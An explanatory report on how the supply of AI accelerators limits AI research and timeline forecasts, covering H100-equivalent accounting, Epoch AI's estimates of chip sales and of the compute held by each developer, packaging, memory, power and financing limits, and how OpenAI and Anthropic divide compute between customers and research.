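# How hardware availability constrains AI research throughput and timeline models

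## What AI research needs hardware for

Companies that develop artificial intelligence do most of their research by experiment. They change something in how a model learns, train a test version and measure whether it improved. Each test occupies specialised chips that the company also wants for other work, such as serving customers. Forecasters who try to predict when AI will gain new capabilities therefore have to judge how tightly the supply of chips limits research. Much of their disagreement is about how much faster a developer could go if it had unlimited researchers but no more chips.

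AI could make the supply of researchers almost unlimited. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) suppose that AI systems reach expert level at AI research and cost about as much to run as today's systems. A single leading developer's chips could then sustain a workforce equivalent to at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. The supply of chips, however, is normally close to fixed over any short period. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. It is still unclear how much a huge research staff could do with existing hardware. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) got opposite answers from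 two models, depending on whether they accounted for the growing demands of experiments at the largest scale.

### Chips and the units for counting them

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI, which is mostly multiplications and additions, vast numbers of which can run at the same time. The main examples are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Engineers count the arithmetic in FLOP (floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication) and measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second. "Compute" means both the work done and the capacity to do it.

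Speed also depends on how precisely the chip stores its numbers. As a rough rule, halving the precision doubles the throughput (*What you need to know about AI chips*, by the research organisation Epoch AI), so chips should be compared at the same precision. The common unit for comparison is the H100-equivalent, or H100e, named after an Nvidia chip released in 2022. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) calculates a chip's H100e by dividing its peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion per second. Amazon's Trainium2 peaks at 1,299 trillion, so it counts as about 0.66 H100e. Nvidia's newer GB200 counts as 2.53.

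A single H100 running at its peak would perform about 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a day and 6.2 × 10²² in a year. Real workloads fall well short of that because chips sit idle while data arrives from memory and other chips. This idle time matters particularly when a trained model is generating text, but H100e doesn't account for it because it measures peak arithmetic. Epoch AI has begun to publish a separate index for such work. According to its *AI chips* page, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. H100e is therefore a reasonable unit for training experiments but a rougher one for estimating how many agents a fleet can run.

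### What competes for the chips

AI developers use accelerators for five purposes, and *Compute Forecast*, the hardware supplement to AI 2027, a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, budgets for all of them. Experiments are test runs meant to find better methods; developers often call the ones that prepare for a particular model "derisking runs". Data generation uses existing models to produce training material for later ones, for instance by having a model attempt many programming problems and keeping the attempts that pass an automatic check. Internal AI agents are trained models that do research work, such as writing code, launching tests and reading the results. The final training run produces a model that the developer releases. The fifth use is running the released model for customers.

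Inference means running a trained model, whether for a customer or for the developer's own research agent. Research and development compute here means all compute except customer inference. Experiments use only part of it, so a company's large reported research budget also covers other uses.

Training, experiments and inference draw on one pool of chips. Anthropic's prospectus, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, describes compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and customer demand as greater than the compute available. Chip time that goes to customers is therefore unavailable for experiments. However, a final training run needs many thousands of closely linked chips, preferably of the latest generation, while small experiments and much inference can run on older ones. For leading designs since Nvidia's V100, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the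 publication of the last frontier model trained on it, and the chips remain in wide use for other work after that.

Company accounts do not clearly separate the uses of compute. OpenAI's reported figures for 2024 listed "training" and "research" compute separately, but how the company distinguished them is unknown, and Epoch AI added the two together. Agents make the uses harder to separate, since an agent that designs a test uses inference compute while it thinks and experiment compute when the test runs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a project in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety for 800 cumulative hours and used roughly $18,000 of compute. That project-wide total does not show how much went to the agents and how much to their experiments.

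A claim that compute will or will not hold back AI research means little unless it is clear which use of compute is meant, because a shortage in one use has different consequences from a shortage in another. The evaluation nonprofit METR (2026) lists training compute, inference compute, experiments and data as separate factors that could limit an acceleration of AI progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models only the inference compute that runs automated researchers, and states that the model does not describe whether a lack of training or experiment compute could stop the intelligence explosion.

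### What an experiment looks like

Suppose a research team has an idea for changing a model's architecture, the layout of its internal calculations. The team's next final training run will use 10²⁶ FLOP, far too much compute to risk on an untested idea. (The sizes in this example are invented round numbers.) So the team trains small models with both the old and new designs at 10¹⁹, 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP. It then measures each model's error in predicting unseen text and plots that error against training compute.

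For each design, the points tend to fall near a smooth curve, which the team extends to 10²⁶. If the new design reaches the same error as the old with a fifth less compute at every size, the change looks worth adopting. If the saving shrinks from a fifth at the smallest size to almost nothing at the largest, the change probably won't help the final run. The change might also help only above some size that the team never tried, in which case the team would drop a good change because of its results on small models.

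All eight runs together take about 2.2 × 10²² FLOP. At 40 per cent of peak speed, the fraction that AI 2027 assumes, about 325 H100s could finish them in a day. If the team distrusts the extrapolation, it might compare the two designs at 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the final run. Those two runs would take 900 times as much compute as the eight small ones and would occupy about 10,000 H100s for a month. Tests like this, which use a substantial fraction of the compute of the largest current training run, are near-frontier experiments. How often researchers need them is probably the most important unknown about their dependence on hardware. Chan and colleagues see evidence on both sides: extrapolation from very small models already works in some cases, but researchers may learn little from small tests about what works at ever larger scales.

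Some AI experiments vary the training data, others vary the rewards a model receives for solving problems, and others change only the speed of the code. Anthropic runs a small version of the last kind with each new model. Claude repeatedly rewrites, runs and times code that trains a small model, trying to make it faster without failing the correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The human time per experiment is therefore falling sharply, but chip time is not falling in the same way because every version of the code still has to run.

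### Two routes from hardware to capability

According to Barnett (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a developer can make models more capable by using more compute to train larger models on more data, or by using more efficient algorithms.

More chips directly allow a larger final training run. A run's compute is the number of chips multiplied by the speed each one achieves and by the length of the run. A developer with no new chips can still enlarge its next run by taking accelerators from other jobs or by training for longer, but both options are limited. Frontier runs can already take three months or more, as Chan and colleagues note, and doubling the length of such a run would delay the model by at least another three months.

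Chips also improve AI indirectly, through experiments. More chips let researchers test more ideas, and the ideas that work raise software efficiency, the capability gained per unit of training compute. A better method improves every later training run without requiring more hardware, so a halt in chip supply would not by itself halt progress. Researchers could keep experimenting on existing chips and accumulating discoveries. Better software can also reduce the compute needed for inference, which frees chips that were serving customers or running agents.

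To put both routes on one scale, forecasters multiply them:

effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

If a developer trains a model with four times the compute of its previous one, and its methods have become three times as efficient, effective compute has risen twelvefold. With the old methods, the developer would have needed twelve times the previous model's hardware or training time to get the same result. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes an early use of the idea in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines, which converted expected progress in algorithms into an equivalent increase in training compute. The conversion is a simplification, since a new method may save a lot of compute at one scale and little at another.

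Tadepalli uses "effective compute" in a different sense, to mean the research labour that a stock of inference chips supplies, measured in researcher-equivalents. That quantity grows when agents need less compute to run, even if nobody has trained a larger model. Here the term always refers to training.

### From the world's chips to one developer's experiments

It is easy to confuse stocks and flows when estimating AI hardware. The chips installed and running at a given moment are a stock. The chips that factories produce in a year are a flow, and so are the FLOP that a fleet performs in a year. Epoch AI's report that new global AI computing capacity doubles every nine months describes the flow of chips sold each quarter. If factories held output level, the stock would still grow, and if they stopped production, researchers would keep the chips they had, less whatever wore out.

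A chip also does not start running on the day it is sold, and it cannot be used for research until it is housed in a building with power. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) cautions that its AMD figures count chips sold, some of which may not yet be running. Epoch AI allows for a delay of between half a quarter and two quarters in its model of OpenAI's fleet.

Research depends on the operating stock, and a chain of five factors leads from there to the experiments of a single developer:

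experiment compute = world operating stock × developer's share × share for research and development × share of that for experiments × utilisation

The world operating stock is the peak capacity, in H100e, of all the AI accelerators that are installed and switched on.

The developer's share is the fraction of that stock the developer can use, whoever owns it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their capacity from cloud companies, while Google DeepMind receives an allocation from its parent, which also rents chips to Anthropic. Cloud companies sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through their own services, and Epoch AI points out that the developers may be unable to move the chips running those services to research. Whether to count these chips in the developer's share depends on the purpose, but a study of research is better off excluding them.

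Research and development gets the hardware that remains after customer inference. Experiments get what is left of that after data generation, internal agents and final training runs. Of the five uses, the share for experiments is the hardest to observe from outside, for the accounting reasons above.

Utilisation is the fraction of peak arithmetic capacity that chips deliver in practice. Chips lose time to breakdowns, gaps between jobs and waiting for data.

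The product is a rate, in H100e or in FLOP per second. Multiplying it by the length of a year gives the FLOP available for experiments in that year. Dividing that total by the FLOP one experiment needs gives experiment throughput, the number of experiments of that size a developer can finish in the year. If experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, a developer can double its chips and still finish no more experiments than before.

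Of the five factors, only the world stock can grow indefinitely, because the other four are fractions that cannot exceed one. If the world stock were frozen, a developer could raise its experiment compute only by taking chips from rivals, turning customers away, giving up data, agents or final training runs, or wasting less chip time, and each of these has a limit. Beyond those limits, even unlimited researchers could speed up research only by choosing better experiments or learning more from smaller ones.

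## How fast accelerator output grows and what limits it

Chip designers do not consistently disclose how many accelerators they sell, so researchers estimate the world's stock from company accounts. Epoch AI keeps a public database of these estimates for Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and the Chinese designer Cambricon.

### Counting chips from revenue

For Nvidia, the largest seller, Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts with the company's quarterly "Compute" revenue and treats 95 to 99 per cent of it as hardware. It splits that revenue among chip models, based mostly on Nvidia's earnings commentary, and divides each model's share by an average price drawn from press reports and analysts. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, for example, Nvidia's Compute revenue was $102.3 billion. If 97 per cent of that was hardware, and Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) brought in 80 per cent of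 the hardware revenue at $28,200 each, Nvidia sold about 2.8 million of them. The full model, which sets the mix quarter by quarter, gives about 2.7 million for calendar 2024.

Price is the least certain input. Published prices for an H100 range from about $20,000 to $40,000, partly because some include the server. If the assumed price is 10 per cent too high, the estimated number of chips will be about 9 per cent too low.

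Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put shipments outside China through October 2025 at 4 million Hoppers and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips, while the model estimates 4.3 million and 2.54 million. A Blackwell counts as about 2.5 H100e, so the model's net shortfall is roughly 0.9 million H100e, or 5 to 6 per cent of the world total at the time. The shortfall would be smaller if many of the missing chips were B100s, a weaker Blackwell chip.

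The evidence is weaker for the other designers. Google buys its TPUs through the chip company Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's statements, and TPU prices from production costs plus Broadcom's margin. The Amazon figures rest mainly on one disclosure of Trainium2 volumes, and the Huawei figures on outside analysts. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the top of most 90 per cent intervals is about twice the bottom. Epoch AI is most confident in its figures for Nvidia and least confident in those for Amazon.

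### The stock and its growth

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from January 2026, put the cumulative total at more than 15 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives about 20 million for the end of 2025. Most of the difference is probably one more quarter of sales: the January data for Nvidia stopped in October, and by then designers were selling about 4 million H100e every three months. (Epoch AI also counts roughly 20 million individual chips shipped by late 2025. The match is a coincidence, since the average chip sold up to then happened to be about as powerful as an H100.)

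Fewer chips were running than had been sold. About 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if a chip takes one quarter to go from sale to operation, and about 12 million if it takes two. The cloud company CoreWeave reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year, which favours the higher figure. However, chip sellers sometimes book a sale before the cloud company receives the hardware, so the lag from sale to operation can be longer than the installation time.

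Epoch AI has published several growth rates for these data:

| Growth per year | What grew | Period | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 6x | capacity sold per quarter | 2023 | Epoch AI, October 2026 |
| 3.3x (90% interval 2.7x to 4.1x) | capacity sold per quarter | since 2022 | Epoch AI, January 2026 |
| about 2.5x | capacity sold per quarter | since 2024 | Epoch AI, October 2026 |
| 2.7x | capacity added in a year | 2025 against 2024 | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
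| about 3x | total stock | during 2025 | Epoch AI, May 2026 |

The rates for quarterly sales differ because they cover different periods. Buyers rushed for H100s in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared, and only the trend that starts in 2022 includes that rush. The trend that starts in 2024 also uses newer data. It is the better guide to the next few years, because a surge from such a small base is unlikely to recur. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI does not find that slowdown statistically significant. The slowdown may also be a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had booked no sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the end of its July quarter.

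In 2025 the total stock grew faster than annual sales because about three-quarters of all the capacity sold by the end of 2024 had been sold in that year alone. Sales in 2025 were 2.7 times those in 2024, which roughly tripled the stock. Extrapolating another 2.5-fold to threefold increase in 2026 would bring the stock to 50 to 60 million H100e by the end of that year.

### Why the unit matters

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that capacity for AI agents had grown 4.6-fold and 8-bit compute 2.6-fold. Much of the gap comes from memory speed, which has improved more than arithmetic speed in newer chips. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chips must read the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, from memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the example of Kimi K2.6, an open model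 with about a trillion weights that fill 500 gigabytes. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips needs almost a thousandth of a second to read them all, however fast it does arithmetic. The rack can serve many users with each reading, but memory speed still limits much of the work.

How much this matters is less clear, because the answer depends on how one models inference. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's memory bandwidth was growing 4.1-fold a year and its compute 3.4-fold, and concluded that inference capacity for a fixed model would grow at close to the compute rate. The November index shows a much wider gap, but it also accounts for communication between chips, which the May calculation did not model separately. In both results, the capacity to run agents grows at least as fast as the compute available for training.

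Based on the November figures, a developer that moved a typical accelerator from experiments to agents would get about 1.8 times as much agent work, per unit of training arithmetic given up, as it would have a year earlier. Hardware growth has therefore increased the supply of automated researchers more than the supply of experiments they can run.

### From yearly sales to the stock

Experiments run on the whole stock of chips, not just this year's, so a change in sales reaches researchers gradually. Suppose that designers have sold 100 million H100e in total, 60 million of them in the past year (invented round numbers). Sales produce those proportions when they have grown 2.5-fold a year for a long time and nobody retires a chip. Next year's sales would be 150 million and the stock would reach 250 million, so the stock also grows 2.5-fold.

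If sales stay flat at 60 million a year, the stock rises to 160 million, then 220 million, then 280 million. It grows 1.6-fold in the first year, 1.4-fold in the second and 1.3-fold in the third. If factories instead held the rate of output they had reached in December, which is above the average for the year, the stock would grow about 1.9-fold in the first year.

Retirements have little effect on the total stock of chips while sales grow quickly, because old chips are then a small share of it, but they have a large effect once sales flatten. Epoch AI estimates that a chip typically lasts three to six years. If every chip lasted four years, sales of 60 million a year could sustain a stock of at most 240 million, and growth would stop after the third year.

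### Spending, price-performance and chip numbers

Adding up the entries in Epoch AI's quarterly table for the third quarters of 2024 and 2025 shows where a year of growth came from:

| | Q3 2024 | Q3 2025 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity sold | 1.36 million H100e | 3.89 million H100e | 2.9 |
| Spending on chips | $28.9 billion | $51.2 billion | 1.8 |
| Capacity per million dollars | 47 H100e | 76 H100e | 1.6 |
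| Chips sold | 2.25 million | 2.70 million | 1.2 |
| Capacity per chip | 0.60 H100e | 1.44 H100e | 2.4 |

The 2.9-fold growth in capacity came from buyers spending 1.8 times as much and getting 1.6 times as much capacity per dollar. The same growth can be split into 1.2 times as many chips and 2.4 times the capacity per chip. Factories' output of processor silicon grew more than the number of chips did, because each Blackwell contains two large pieces of it where a Hopper has one.

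Capacity per dollar grew unusually fast in these twelve months, compared with a long-run rate of about 30 per cent a year, as Blackwell replaced Hopper as Nvidia's main product. A year without a new generation would probably bring a smaller gain. Some of the past improvement also came from storing numbers with fewer bits, and Epoch AI sees little room for further reductions now that common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4.

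Spending by the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies, has grown by about 70 per cent a year. With the usual 30 per cent annual gain in capacity per dollar, annual sales of compute would grow about 2.2-fold each year, somewhat below the recent 2.5-fold. To keep growing 2.5-fold without chips improving faster, the industry would have to raise its spending about 1.9-fold every year.

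Chip shipments can still jump. Broadcom's TPU shipments rose about 65 per cent between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, according to Epoch AI. The computing capacity of those shipments doubled to 2 million H100 equivalents, about half the combined capacity that all tracked designers sold in the same quarter a year earlier.

### Packaging, memory and fabs

An accelerator needs a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It also needs advanced packaging, which joins the two closely enough for data to move between them at full speed. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all the leading logic dies in its chip factories, called fabs. Its packaging process is called CoWoS.

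According to Epoch AI, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon took over 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity in 2025 and over 90 per cent of its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by value, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic production. A chip designer that needs more logic can outbid phone and laptop makers for existing capacity. There were few other buyers to outbid for packaging and memory, so accelerator output could grow only as fast as suppliers added capacity or designers got more computation out of each package.

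TSMC's packaging capacity grew from roughly 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 37,500 a year later and 70,000 at the end of 2025 (midpoints of analysts' ranges), a 2.6-fold increase followed by a 1.9-fold one. Supply still seems to be short. In *The AI Hardware Primer*, williamdavid quotes TSMC's chief executive as calling packaging "so tight it is limiting my customers' growth" and reports that buyers have reserved all of the capacity through 2027. This evidence is second-hand, so it deserves less weight than the 2025 estimates.

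Memory may have been the tighter limit by late 2025. That December, an executive vice president of Micron, one of the three main producers, described the gap between demand and supply as the most significant of his 25 years in the industry. Epoch AI's *FAQ*, however, gives a probability of about 5 per cent that the demand it tracked exceeded the total supply of HBM in 2025, and about zero for packaging. But some of the remaining memory may never have been available to the four designers. In the last quarter of 2024, about 38 per cent of HBM went to other buyers, when Chinese companies were reportedly stockpiling it before US export controls took effect.

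Each new chip also tends to carry more memory than the last: 80 gigabytes in an H100, 141 in an H200, and about 100 more in a B300 than in a B200. By May 2026, memory made up nearly two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A rise in memory prices therefore now adds substantially to the price of compute, even when logic dies keep improving.

Fabs limited output less, though that may not last. If AI's use of advanced wafers grew 2.5-fold a year from 12 per cent of total output, and that total stayed flat, AI would need more wafers than fabs produce by the third year. Demand for wafers should grow more slowly than compute because newer designs do more arithmetic per wafer, and TSMC is also building new fabs. The larger risk for logic chips may be that TSMC makes nearly all the dies, mostly in Taiwan, with lithography machines that only the Dutch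 company ASML produces.

### Power and finance

Finished accelerators need electricity to run experiments. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the power capacity of the largest single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and builders have taken some of the largest sites from empty land to operation in under two years. Epoch AI estimates that the largest site's computing capacity has doubled every seven months. Power capacity has therefore grown 2.3-fold a year and computing capacity 3.3-fold. The ratio of these rates, about 1.4, matches the 40 per cent a year by which leading chips have become more energy-efficient.

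Compute per dollar and compute per watt have improved at about the same rate, so a dollar's worth of new chips draws about as much power as it did years ago. Total power demand therefore rises roughly in line with cumulative spending on hardware. A power shortage would at first lengthen the delay between a chip's sale and its operation without reducing sales, because companies could keep buying chips they couldn't yet power. CoreWeave's shorter installation times are mild evidence against such a shortage in late 2025, but they come from a single company.

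Finance is now closer to limiting growth. Capital spending on AI chips and data centres was nearing an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1 per cent of world economic output. In the United States, investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4 per cent of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, double its earlier share. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, the companies as a group would have to borrow, sell shares or draw down savings to keep building at the same pace.

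An August 2026 analysis by Campbell Hutcheson for Epoch AI, using Anthropic as a case study, concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for leading developers. Financing would get harder later, because another two years of 70 per cent growth would take annual spending from $1 trillion to $2.9 trillion, nearly 3 per cent of today's world output. Investors seem unlikely to fund many more years of such growth unless AI revenue grows on a similar scale.

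### Lead times

An essay by Epoch AI, which uses figures from mid-2025, argues that growth in compute must slow as investments get larger. It rests on estimates of how long a single developer would wait for its next expansion:

| Main constraint | Developer's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
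| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Significantly upgrading a fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Investors are unsure of the returns, so according to the essay they will probably proceed in steps. They might pay for a tenfold expansion, wait until the resulting models earn money, and only then decide on the next one. Each tenfold expansion adds about a year to the lead time, so the decisions come further and further apart. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute at the time and was expanding it 2.2-fold a year, which would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With the longer lead times, the essay's forecast is around 2035. The added lead time is uncertain, since a later passage implies eight months per tenfold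 expansion instead of a year and gives four months as a possible minimum.

Deliveries grow more slowly while lead times are getting longer, or when buyers wait to see the results of one order before placing the next. A long but constant lead time does not slow growth by itself. If a company places an order every year, each 2.5 times as large as the last, and every order takes three years to arrive, deliveries still grow 2.5-fold a year.

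Buyers showed little restraint in early 2026. In April alone, Anthropic signed multi-gigawatt expansions with both Amazon and Google, and OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year, triple its 2025 spending. Investors also had evidence of demand before the new hardware arrived, because Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter on chips that were already running.

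Rental deals are also now larger than the table shows. Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre (about 300,000 H100e) and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. A developer with enough money can skip years of construction if someone else has already built the data centre. Increasing the world's total compute still requires construction, because xAI can no longer use the chips that Anthropic rents.

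That difference makes individual developers a poor test of the argument. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, well above the 2.2-fold growth the essay gives for the value of its compute, but much of the fourfold growth came from taking a larger share of the world's chips. World sales are a better test, and they have kept growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 with no clear further slowdown, which counts against a large effect so far. But it is too early to dismiss the argument, because chips ordered in 2025 that depend on a new fab would not arrive until about 2029 or 2030.

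Lead times matter more if demand jumps suddenly, for example if automated researchers made every chip several times more valuable within a few months. Even factories with spare capacity would need about four months to deliver extra chips, because TSMC fabricates a logic die about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it about 8 weeks before. Packaging and memory had little spare capacity in 2025. New lithography equipment takes 12 to 18 months to arrive, and a major fab upgrade takes about two years in all. For at least the first year, a developer that wanted many more chips than it had ordered would have to get most of them from other users.

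## How hardware is divided between customers and research

Josh You of Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's accelerator capacity running at the end of 2025. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, or 10 to 15 per cent of the world's operating stock. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20 to 30 per cent. Each developer has to divide its chips between paying customers and research.

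### Who uses the world's accelerators

In September, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gave updated estimates for the end of 2025:

| Developer | Compute used (median, H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
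| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The medians add up to 6.1 million H100e. That is 38 per cent of the operating stock if chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, and 51 per cent if they take two. The 51 per cent figure is probably too high, since a longer delay would also reduce the number of chips running at Google and Meta.

The intervals for Google and Meta are wide because outsiders know roughly how many chips the parent companies own but not how many their AI labs get. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute. It says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to outsiders and runs Gemini models for business customers. DeepMind shares the other half with internal systems such as content recommendation. Meta owned about a tenth of the world's AI compute, and third parties thought that recommendation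 systems used half of it in mid-2025.

The rest of the world's chips probably serve smaller developers of language models, companies that run openly released models, and systems for recommendations, images, biology and robotics. A leading developer can bid for that capacity, so its compute can grow faster than factory output for a while.

### From electricity and cloud bills to chips

OpenAI's figure is the best supported of the five because the company disclosed its data centre power capacity, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI uses power capacity to estimate the number of chips. An H100, with its share of the server and other computing equipment, draws about 1,450 watts, so a megawatt powers about 690 H100e. A GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e, so a megawatt of GB200s provides about 1,210 H100e. A fleet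 with three Hopper chips for every two Blackwells averages about 945 H100e per megawatt, which gives OpenAI 1.8 million H100e at 1.9 gigawatts. The full model also includes older, less efficient chips and gives 1.74 million.

OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts may cover cooling and other building systems as well as computing equipment. Epoch AI puts the chance of this at 10 per cent. If the figure does include them, OpenAI had only a little over 1 million H100 equivalents.

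As a check, the analyst estimates a company's annual rate of cloud spending at the end of the year and divides it by the hourly rental price of the hardware. For Anthropic at the end of 2024, the estimated rate was about $3.58 billion a year and the price was about $1.95 per H100e-hour. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, that would rent about 209,000 H100e running continuously.

Cloud spending implies that OpenAI had 1.64 million H100e at the end of 2025, within 6 per cent of the estimate from power. The two methods agreed much less closely for the end of 2024, when cloud spending implied 506,000 and power 384,000. The close agreement for 2025 may therefore be partly luck, although the error ranges overlap in both years.

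The evidence for Anthropic's 2025 figure is weaker. The figure is based on a memo in which OpenAI, a rival, told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet press reports put Anthropic's cloud bill at only 42 per cent of OpenAI's. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* later reported a somewhat higher total from the prospectus, $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure, but that is still only 45 per cent of OpenAI's reported bill. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, and it relies more on Google's and Amazon's cheaper chips, which could explain the gap. One Amazon campus in Indiana, apparently built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100e, so a total far below 1 million seems unlikely.

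### How long leading developers can outgrow the industry

You illustrates the limit on bidding for other users' chips with a simple projection. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20 per cent of the world's compute, their compute quadruples every year, and the world's triples. Their share then rises by a third each year:

| Years from the start | Share of world compute |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
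| 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 47% |
| 4 | 63% |
| 5 | 84% |

The two companies' share of the world's compute doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80 per cent in five. In the sixth year they would need more chips than exist. From then on, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's total.

The date depends heavily on the growth rates. If the world's stock grows 2.5-fold a year, the recent rate for chip sales, and OpenAI and Anthropic still quadruple theirs each year, they pass 80 per cent in three years. But they may not keep quadrupling. OpenAI expects "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, and reaching 12 gigawatts would mean 2.5-fold annual growth in power. If chips also become 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year, its compute would grow about 3.5-fold a year. If Anthropic grew at the same rate and the world's stock grew 2.5-fold a year, the two companies would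 reach 80 per cent in about four years.

In practice the slowdown would probably start well before that, because other users also have profitable work for their chips, and some of them own the data centres. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply its compute and compete with it, could "prioritize their own compute needs" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

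Once the leading developers have used up this headroom, they can keep quadrupling their compute each year only if the whole industry does the same. If capacity per dollar improves by 30 per cent a year, spending on AI hardware would have to roughly triple annually. Starting from $1 trillion, it would pass $9 trillion after two years, around 9 per cent of today's world output. According to You, such growth is feasible only if AI dramatically accelerates the economy, but he does not expect progress to stop when the headroom runs out.

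### How much goes to research

OpenAI's 2024 spending figures come from documents it showed investors that September, which journalists later saw. They listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. The research figure was one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion of research compute bought in 2024, for a research and development total of $5 billion. A three-year spread would raise the total to $6 billion. In either case, research and development took about three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending. The split is approximate because the documents included projections for the last quarter of the year.

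The table compares this with later years and other developers. The 2025 figures for Anthropic and two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, come from Epoch AI. The figures for the first half of 2026 come from Tom's Hardware's analysis of Anthropic's prospectus.

| Developer and period | Research and development compute | Customer inference | Research and development share |
|---|---|---|---|
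| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | – | – | about half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.9 billion | at most $3.0 billion | at least 66% |
| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

These are shares of spending. They would match shares of capacity only if research and customers used equally expensive chips.

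The share OpenAI devoted to research and development fell sharply in 2025, but the amount of hardware used for it still grew. Applying each year's share to the fleet at the end of that year gives about 280,000 H100e for research and development in 2024 and 870,000 in 2025, a threefold increase, while the whole fleet grew 4.5-fold. On this estimate, OpenAI's research and development had about 5 per cent of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025. The true figure is lower if customers' share was still rising through the year.

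OpenAI's leaked accounts allow a rough test of the even split. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) reports on audited documents that the Financial Times also verified. *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (Jacobs) gives the main figures. OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, including salaries and other non-compute expenses. Of that, $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, its main cloud supplier. The cost of revenue, which is probably mostly inference, was $7.5 billion.

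If the Microsoft payments were all for compute and the cost of revenue was all inference, research and development took 59 per cent of their combined $18.1 billion. Both assumptions are doubtful, since that total exceeds the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute that year. Some of the cost of serving free users may also be recorded under sales and marketing, which would bring the split closer to even. The accounts are therefore consistent with research and development taking between half and three-fifths of compute spending.

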